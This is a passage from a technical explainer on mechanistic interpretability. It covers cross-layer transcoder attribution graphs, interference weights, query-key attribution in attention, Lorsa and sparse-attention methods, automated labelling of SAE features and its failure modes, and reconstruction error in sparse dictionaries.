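A path that ends in an error node counts in part toward completeness but not toward the replacement score, so long paths lower the replacement score more. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, two-step paths keep 64% of their influence and four-step paths keep 41%. For one prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, a CLT and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Across the researchers' test prompts, switching to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change.

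The way a CLT selects its active features also affects the scores. The original CLTs used JumpReLU, which doesn't let researchers set the number of active features directly. TopK does, but its simplest version gives every layer the same quota. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the features of all layers together by their strength times ‖D_i‖, and keeps the top features from any layer at each token.

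They trained CLTs with 32,768 features per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, and built attribution graphs for 100 prompts. Every variant in the table is a CLT, including "per-layer TopK", which differs from the cross-layer version only by selecting ten features at each layer. L0 is summed over all layers.

| Activation rule | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
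| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-layer TopK moved features to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. Most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active features per token, while the last layer averaged 0.9. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. The fixed total also made it easier to skip inactive features during training, and each training step ran 2.9 times as fast as in the researchers' baseline implementation.

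At the same L0, the replacement score rose by 0.04 and completeness by only 0.008. The comparison with JumpReLU is less clear, because 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped activating and its L0 stayed above the target of 360. JumpReLU had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. A higher replacement score can therefore come from a denser graph rather than a more accurate dictionary.

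Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but both models are smaller than Qwen3-8B-Base.

### Why one graph can't cover every prompt

An attribution graph explains a single prediction. Like single-layer transcoders, CLTs also have fixed weights between features, so in principle researchers could draw one wiring diagram for all prompts. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the weight from feature s to feature t is

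V_st = (Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_s^ℓ) · e_t

But when Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest of these weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap. This interference gives almost every pair of features a nonzero weight, whether or not the two ever interact. Even among the largest millionth of positive weights in a sample from the 18-layer model, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

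In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem by training two models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, each from a different random start. The weights that served the task were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference. A graph for one prompt contains only the features active on it, so it leaves out connections between features that never occur together.

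To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues correct each weight for how often its features are active together. They multiply it by the source's average strength, where tokens count in proportion to the target's strength:

V_st · E[z_s z_t] / E[z_t]

Suppose an unrelated feature has a weight of 0.9 to the target but is never active with it. Its adjusted weight is 0. A related feature with a weight of 0.3 and a weighted average strength of 4 has an adjusted weight of 1.2, so it now ranks higher.

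For the game feature, this adjustment made many more of the top connections interpretable. But it can push tiny weights to the top if the features they connect often occur together. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjustment removes a connection that matters.

Limiting the set of features works better on a narrow task. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 fed into features for sums that end in 5.

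*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows that interference also occurs in a trained language model, a one-layer transformer. When the input is "ACETYLCHOLIN", the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", supports the continuation "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model outweigh it, and the model correctly predicts "E".

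Removing interference still doesn't make the whole model readable. Turner and colleagues expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, then removed the weights with the smallest estimated effect on the output probabilities. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But keeping just 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, badly damaged its predictions.

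In a random sample, nearly half the weights lowered the loss on average. The researchers estimate that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit, but that is still about eight million weights for a one-layer model. They suspect that a better filter wouldn't reduce this number much, and that a simpler description would need units other than the tokens and transcoder features they used.

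## How is the movement of information between tokens explained?

An attention head has two separable parts. The QK part (for query and key) determines where the head attends, and the OV part (for output and value) determines what it copies from there. Let x_q be the activation at the query position, where the head writes, and x_k the activation at a key position, which can be the same token or an earlier one. Leaving out layer normalisation and a constant scaling factor, the head computes

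s(q,k) = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k)

a(q,k) = exp(s(q,k)) / Σ_k′ exp(s(q,k′))

output(q) = Σ_k a(q,k) W_O W_V x_k

The first line gives each key position a score. The second, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. These two lines are the QK part, and the third is the OV part.

An attribution graph takes the weights a(q,k) as given, so it can trace what each head copied from each token but doesn't cover the first two lines.

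### What is missing from an induction graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, which means repeating whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. In the attribution graph for this prompt, a strong edge runs from features on the first "Sally" directly to the "Sally" logit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this isn't a useful explanation, because it shows that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that token instead of "visiting" or "sad".

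Induction usually takes two steps. At "Sally", one head attends to the previous token and records that it was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", another head looks for a token that followed "Aunt" and copies the name it finds there. The frozen graph includes both copying steps but not the search. If we remove the record that "Sally" followed "Aunt", the frozen attention weights stay the same and the second head still copies "Sally".

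### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain the search by breaking down the score. If we write W_QK for W_Qᵀ W_K, the first line becomes

s(q,k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each activation when the other is held fixed. We can now replace each activation with its SAE decomposition, Σ_i z_i d_i + b_dec + ε, and multiply out:

s(q,k) = Σ_i Σ_j z_i(q) z_j(k) (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms that involve a bias or an error

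Each term in the double sum is the product of the strength of a query-side feature, the strength of a key-side feature and a fixed weight for the pair. With the bias and error terms included, the sum equals the attention score exactly. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution and list the terms by size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an "Aunt" feature has strength 2 at the second "Aunt". The first "Sally" has a feature for names of aunts and uncles (strength 3) and another for first names (strength 2). The query-side bias also contributes.

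| Query side | Name of an aunt or uncle | First name |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" feature | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Bias | 0 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |

The score for "Sally" is 4.0. If the only two other positions each score 1, "Sally" gets an attention weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2e), or about 0.91. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature, its score falls to 1 and its attention weight falls to 1/3.

The largest term, 3.0, disappears if we remove either of its two features, so we attribute it to the pair. We can summarise a single feature by its marginal contribution, the sum of all its terms, which is 3.4 for the "Aunt" feature.

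### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use these scores in a graph, researchers need to know which heads carried each edge. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can pass through one of the heads or none at each layer, which allows 13⁵ = 371,293 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Several heads can still contribute to an edge, but no route passes through more than one. For a source feature s at position k and a target feature t at position q, the contribution of head h is

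z_s z_t (d_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h d_s) a_h(q,k)

They call this the head loading. For an edge of interest, they pick the heads with the largest loadings and examine those heads' QK attributions.

Without transcoders, however, edges through the MLP blocks again depend on the prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing or supplementing attention layers with sparse dictionaries, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

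### What the case studies found

In the "Sally" example, the heads that carried the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The earlier step relied on pairs of "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side.

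Several kinds of query-key feature pair can contribute independently to one attention score. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text stops after the second "Mary", query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side features for the token after "Mary". Aunt-or-uncle features on the query side also interact with those on the key side. The cross terms between these two groups are weak, so no single pair of directions can describe the head's behaviour.

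The method also helped explain how the model gives the opposite of a word. Given the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"), the model normally answers "grand" ("big"). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed query-side "opposite" features, the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible" ("weak").

For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the attention heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features. The researchers tested this by weakening those features on the correct option, B, and adding them to A or C. But they couldn't work out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

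When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red, tracing back from "Yes" and "No" led to similar features on the word "banana", which didn't explain why the answers differed. The attention heads explained the difference. "Concordance heads" attended to "banana" when the stated colour was yellow, and "discordance heads" did so when it was red. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one it was given.

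These interventions are good evidence that the attributed features affect attention, but they cover only a few prompts in one model. In the "Sally" experiment, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect this many were needed because when one head stops attending, a later head compensates. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions for the same effect.

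### Competing positions and too many pairs

QK attribution explains the attention score of one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. If one of the other two positions in the worked example had scored 7, the weight on "Sally" would have been about 5%, even with its own score and terms unchanged. Adding 3 to every score would not have changed any of the weights. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

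The number of terms is another difficulty. With 100 active features, a bias and an error on each side, a single head's score for one pair of positions has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. One query position in a 1,000-token text can therefore involve more than ten million. Head loadings narrow the search, but they don't reduce the number of terms in any one score.

In many models, the attention score also depends on information that isn't in the residual stream, because rotary position embeddings change the query and key transformations according to each token's position. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for future work. Position could matter for induction, because a text may mention several aunts and the head may need to find the most recent one.

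*Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an attempt to learn a simpler set of pairs. The method, "QK diagonalization", trains query-side and key-side features together and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same index, so n features on each side have n possible interactions instead of n². When each feature read a single direction, the method reproduced the model's attention patterns poorly with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, however large the dictionary was. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single directions are too simple for this task, and they have moved on to features that read several directions at once.

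*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights alone to calculate how much attention each SAE feature would give every other feature in the dictionary. It then identifies "query specialists", which concentrate their attention on a few features, and "key hubs", which receive a lot of attention from their strongest queries. This avoids going through prompts one by one, but in a real text attention is divided among the tokens present, not among all the features in a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the interacting parts of queries and keys without training SAEs or anything else.

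### Dictionaries for what attention writes

Researchers can also train an SAE on the output of an attention layer. This output is a sum over heads and source positions, so they can calculate how much each head and source token contributed to a feature's pre-activation. Jermyn and colleagues found that many of these features were interpretable, including some for induction. They added the features to attribution graphs alongside a cross-layer transcoder, so that the graphs showed the layer and position at which attention acted. This helped less than they expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it. The SAE doesn't show why a head attended to a token, because it is trained only on the attention layer's output.

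Multitoken transcoders (MTCs) add the movement itself. An MTC encodes features at the source token, moves their strengths to other tokens and decodes them there. Each feature moves according to its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

z_i(q) = Σ_k [Σ_h w_ih a_h(q,k)] z_i(k)

Here z_i(k) is the feature's strength at the source, z_i(q) is its strength at the destination, and w_ih is head h's share of the mixture. MTCs therefore show what moves and where, but they take the attention patterns from the original model.

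Jermyn and colleagues used the mixtures to test whether several heads share one job, which researchers call attention superposition. On an 18-layer model, they compared ordinary MTCs with a version that assigned each feature to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features seemed harder to interpret. The sharing may also extend across layers, since an SAE trained on value vectors from two layers together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same normalised error. If several heads do one job together, listing each head's QK terms gives only fragments of the explanation. Jermyn and colleagues present all of this as preliminary.

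### Replacing the attention layer

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train it to predict the attention layer's output from its input, much as a transcoder does for an MLP block. Each Lorsa head reads one direction from the source tokens and writes one direction at the destination:

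z_h(q) = Σ_k a_h(q,k) (v_h · x_k)

output(q) = Σ_{h in top K} z_h(q) o_h

Here v_h is the direction the head reads, o_h is the direction it writes, and only the K heads with the largest z_h(q) contribute. Unlike an MTC, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, and 64 are active per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads in each layer, and 128 are active per token.

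Some learned heads have very specific functions. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In Pythia-160M, a Lorsa head that repeats the word "you" corresponds almost equally to two original heads in layer 5. He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the learned units are spread over several original heads.

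They also had a language model explain Lorsa heads and attention-output SAE features in Pythia-160M, then test its explanations. Of 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15. Lorsa's errors correlated in both direction and size with those of an attention SAE on the same layer, so switching to Lorsa may not recover what the SAE misses.

Lorsa doesn't fully separate the reasons for attending. Performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced the number of query and key dimensions, so they kept the original number and made groups of Lorsa heads share query and key weights. As a result, the 6,000 heads per layer in Pythia have only 96 independent QK circuits. Even with this sharing, a layer has eight times as many parameters as the original. Most Lorsa heads also never became active, and attention SAEs had the same problem. This may be partly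 because attention outputs tend to occupy relatively few dimensions, which *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) identifies as a challenge for sparse dictionaries.

Lorsa and transcoders together can replace both the attention and MLP blocks. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, calls the result a Complete Replacement Model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public tool that draws graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent Lorsa heads. Selecting a triangle shows examples of the tokens it draws information from, along with the features and query-key pairs that contributed most to its attention score. A reader can therefore see what information moved and why, but the announcement gives no figures for how closely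 the graphs match the original model.

### Training the model to use less attention

Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every pair of query and key positions in each head. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss close to its original value. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections stayed open, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with the original 3.48. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with the original 2.25.

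On a task where GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge's strength took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Computing these contributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

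For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the "small" logit, compared with more than forty in the original model. The "opposite" features acted mainly on the key side, together with the "large" features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, suppressing "opposite" features on the query side changed the answer. The two models may therefore find antonyms in different ways, although Draye and colleagues say their results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues.

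A graph of the sparse model may not describe the original, because retraining may have reorganised the model's computation to meet the new constraint. A similar loss doesn't show that the original used the same few connections. The texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Draye and colleagues didn't train transcoders on OLMo because it would have taken too much computation.

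## How do features and paths get their labels?

Training an SAE or a transcoder produces only numbered features. People or language models later give them names such as "say DAG" or "Aunt". The names don't affect the strengths or edges in a graph, but readers depend on the names to understand what a path means.

### Explaining a feature from examples

Dictionaries are too large for people to label every feature, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for labeling features and applied it to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first recorded where each feature was active in 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they then showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, marking the active tokens and listing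 their activation strengths, and asked it for a short explanation.

To score an explanation, they test whether it helps a language model recognise which new texts activate the feature. In the simplest test, called detection, the scoring model reads the explanation and several excerpts, and answers yes or no for each excerpt. One example in their prompt has the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The five excerpts mention a tight end, months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, videos about tragedies, and a tackle and a guard. The right answer is yes for the first and last excerpts and no for the others. A scorer that took the explanation to cover every football position would also say yes to the defensive end and get four out of five right, an accuracy of 0.8.

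The scores use 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't, so guessing gives about 0.5. The median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random explanations.

This even split makes broad explanations look better than they are. Suppose a scorer recognises 90% of the activating excerpts and wrongly accepts 10% of the others, which gives it an accuracy of 0.9. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. If 100 out of 100,000 ordinary excerpts activate the feature, the scorer will find 90 of them but also accept 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of its yes answers will be right.

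In a second test, fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with individual tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. For one Gemma feature, an explanation about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the contexts in which the feature responds to it. Across 81 explanations, human ratings agreed better with fuzzing than with detection (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.59).

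The explanation also depends on which excerpts the explaining model is given. For one feature, the excerpts that activated it most strongly led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and "Buffy", and the new explanation scored 0.95 and 0.93. But a wider sample can also make the explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, while the explanation from the strongest excerpts scored 0.89 on both tests.

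Explanations based on the strongest examples were generally better at rejecting texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that activate it weakly. This matters for tracing because a feature can affect a prediction at a strength far below its maximum. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations are often polysemantic, so a label that fits a feature's strongest examples may not fit it on the prompt being traced. A high score also doesn't show that an SAE has learned the model's own features, since random baselines came close to trained SAEs on several measures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

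### What activates a feature and what it does

Detection and fuzzing test input-side labels, which describe the texts that activate a feature. Output-side labels describe the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern in common, and its detection score was only 0.6.

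To score an output-side label, they change the feature's strength while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the label seems to a scoring model that has read the result:

S = E[log p(label | altered text)] − E[log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the average log probability rises from −12 to −9, the score is 3, meaning the label has become about 20 times as probable. A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a few words, which is easy to describe, so the researchers compare only interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some features that seem meaningless from their inputs have effects that people can describe.

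In attribution graphs, input features are common in early layers and "say X" features are common in late ones. Ameisen and colleagues found both fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers took more work. The researchers looked at the texts that activated them, the tokens they directly promoted or suppressed, and the features they were connected to. They sometimes started from an automatic label but found human labels more reliable. Using a feature's neighbours to label it is practical, but it means the path can't serve as independent evidence for the label.

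*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* derives both kinds of label from the weights, without using any text. On the input side, it compares a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for their Polish surname feature. On the output side, it compares the decoder vector with the vectors the model uses to calculate each token's logit. A feature passes if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", and another promotes words for "your" in several languages.

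On the output side, an average of 24.01% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. The researchers set them at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, so half the features in that layer pass each test. The share of that layer's features that pass all three tests would be 12.5% if the tests were independent and 50% if they always agreed.

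The pattern across layers changed much less when the researchers moved the cutoffs. In both Gemma models, which use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, the share was highest near the beginning and the end. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate vectors for the two tasks. Its input-side labels worked mainly in the first third of the model, while the share of features with output-side labels rose from almost zero to more than 50% at the last layer.

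Ablations supported the output-side labels. Removing a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed, in at least 88% of pairs at every layer the researchers tested. The test favoured the passing features because the researchers used the text that activated each of them most strongly.

Features that fail the test may still do something important. In most Gemma layers, they had larger query-key scores than features that passed. Ablating features whose weights suggested a specialised role in attention changed the next layer's attention far more than ablating similar features without such a role. A list of tokens can't describe a feature that mainly changes where the next layer attends.

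*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a feature directly from its decoder vector. The model could explain features that weren't in its training data, including some from other dictionaries. This avoids collecting examples for every new feature, but an explanation based on the decoder vector alone may describe the feature's effect more accurately than what activates it.

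### Naming groups, chains and graphs

Grouping a graph's features into supernodes takes a lot of human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to test. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed.

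A supernode's name may also be wrong for the same features in another text, because it is a claim only about their role on one prompt. In the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the supernode for his name includes features for other celebrities and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they share the property that matters for the prompt.

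Labels can be much more exact in a narrow domain. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity over all pairs of two-digit numbers, so the labels don't depend on a sample of examples. A person still has to put the pattern in each plot into words.

Probe prompts, which are short sentences that each mention one concept from the original text, can automate part of the work on a graph. For the basketball prompt, one probe might be "An American athlete is Michael Jordan" and another "A sport played with a hoop is basketball". A feature that is always strongest on "Jordan" gets the label "Jordan", while one that is strongest on "is" just before "basketball" gets the label "say basketball". Features with the same label form a supernode. People still choose or check the concepts and set the thresholds, and the labels can't include a concept that nobody probed.

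Naming a chain of matched features is also difficult, because each feature already has its own label. Calling Laptev and colleagues' whole flow graph "particle physics", for example, would hide the unrelated label at layer 0. Terms such as "translated" and "newborn" describe where a feature came from, so they don't help name what the chain represents.

Features in a chain may respond to different things even if they all have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand for their sparse feature circuits. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, although the notes on those features describe some as active in algebra and others in scientific text. Of the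 106 labels used more than once, 60 appeared at more than one layer.

The amount of repetition is probably unusual, because much of the original research was about subject-verb agreement and so produced many features for nouns and verbs. But repetition also weakens the evidence for matching. Several studies checked their matches by comparing the descriptions of the paired features, and two different features for plural nouns would pass that check.

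Detection scores don't reveal such collisions, because an explanation that predicts when one feature is active can fit a hundred others equally well. McCann proposes a test on pairs of similar features, in which a scorer uses an explanation to tell the texts that activate only one feature from the texts that activate only the other. If the explanation fits both features, the scorer can only guess. McCann didn't run this test on the 722 features.

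### Trying to prove a label wrong

A label looks accurate if the test includes no texts that could expose its mistakes. Random texts rarely expose them, since most have nothing to do with the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the label "legal language", a contract that leaves the feature inactive would be a counterexample. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and ignore polysemanticity, and that their harder test exposes biases in existing methods.

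Other researchers check for mistakes as part of the labelling. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the model and revises them. One test in *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write new text from the explanation, then checks whether that text activates the feature. This can catch a label that describes the original examples but misses what triggers the feature. It is less likely to catch a label that is too narrow, because the new text will cover only the cases the label mentions.

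In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. This was enough to activate 45–90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

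A language model wrote counterexamples for the remaining features in the analysis. One supposed reasoning feature activated on an informal complaint about a noisy coffee machine but not on a mathematical argument in a different style. None of the features met all the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. These criteria are strict, because a feature must stay inactive on typical reasoning phrases in other texts and stay active when the argument is reworded. The result also concerns only individual features, so it doesn't rule out that several features represent reasoning together.

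The sparsity penalty may help explain why features pick up such cues. Suppose an activation has a strength of 2 along one direction, for the word "wait", and a strength of 0.2 along each of 100 other directions. If the directions are all perpendicular, both parts of the activation have a length of 2. If the dictionary also contains every direction, an L1 penalty with λ = 1 lowers each strength by 0.5, but not below zero. The "wait" feature keeps a strength of 1.5, and the other 100 features fall to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised dictionary, and a similar one for TopK.

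### A wrong label on a correct path

Suppose a model is given "7 × 8 = 54. Wait," and continues with "no". In a hypothetical graph, feature F is active on "Wait" and has a strong edge to feature G, which raises the logit for "no". If F's label is "noticing an error", the path suggests that the model detected the error and began to correct it. If F responds only to the word "Wait", the path shows only that "no" often follows "Wait", and the model may not have checked the multiplication.

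Ablating F would lower the logit for "no" in both cases, so this test can confirm the arrows but not the label. The edges into F might help, since a feature that detects errors should receive information about the numbers. But that information could be hidden in an error node or in the frozen attention weights. Changing 54 to 56 is a more direct test. If F stays just as active, it doesn't detect the error, even though every arrow in the original graph was correct.

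## How much of the computation does reconstruction error hide?

Even an accurate feature label describes only what the dictionary captured. What the dictionary missed is reconstruction error, which appears in graphs as error nodes that nobody can label. Even a small error can matter if later layers depend on it, and a large error matters less if a bigger dictionary would remove it.

### Dictionary size

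In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as dictionaries grow. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's residual stream until the error stopped improving. For an SAE with n features, k of them active at a time, they fitted the normalised error with this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as n grows. The second doesn't contain n, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. The formula gives these values:

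| Features in the dictionary | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times as large lowers the error only from 0.42 to 0.30. Halving the part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove takes about 70 times as many features at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128. Activating more features also slightly lowers the part that remains at any dictionary size. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, and the formula holds only when k is much smaller than the number of entries in the activation.

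The researchers didn't expect a permanent error, but including one made their fits substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features. Pure noise would be the extreme case, because adding features hardly helps to reconstruct it. With k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

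The 16-million-feature SAE's remaining error degraded GPT-4 about as much as cutting its training compute by nine-tenths. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary size, the rise in the model's loss closely followed the reconstruction error. This relationship did not always hold when they changed the number of active features after training.

### Layers and sites

For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the attention heads' outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. FVU was about the same at all three sites, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss the most.

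A likely reason is that a block's output is only one of the terms that sum to the residual stream. If the stream has 100 times the variance of one MLP block's output and FVU is 0.1 at both sites, the squared error is also 100 times as large in the stream. Replacing the stream with its reconstruction puts errors into everything the later layers read, while the rest of the stream stays exact if only the MLP output is replaced.

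*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different order in Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, where reconstructions of the attention output did the most damage. He and colleagues suggest this is because attention outputs depend more on interactions between tokens, but that would apply to Gemma too, so it doesn't explain why the orders differ. The two groups also measured attention at different points, McDougall and colleagues before the matrix that maps the heads' outputs back to the residual stream, and He and colleagues after it. We therefore can't assume either order holds for other models.

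The damage in Qwen3-1.7B also depended on depth. Reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, then gradually improved towards the end. This complicates tracing because every path from the input must cross the early layers where the reconstructions are poor.

A larger dictionary didn't always help. For attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 features preserved performance less consistently across layers than SAEs with 16,000. At one early layer, the larger SAEs explained unusually little variance at both L0 settings. He et al. suspect that the extra features split stable patterns into less consistent pieces. So although the curve for GPT-4 is smooth, a larger dictionary won't necessarily improve every training run.

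Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. Two SAEs that explain nearly the same share of variance can therefore miss different amounts of what the model uses. McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem to measure how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

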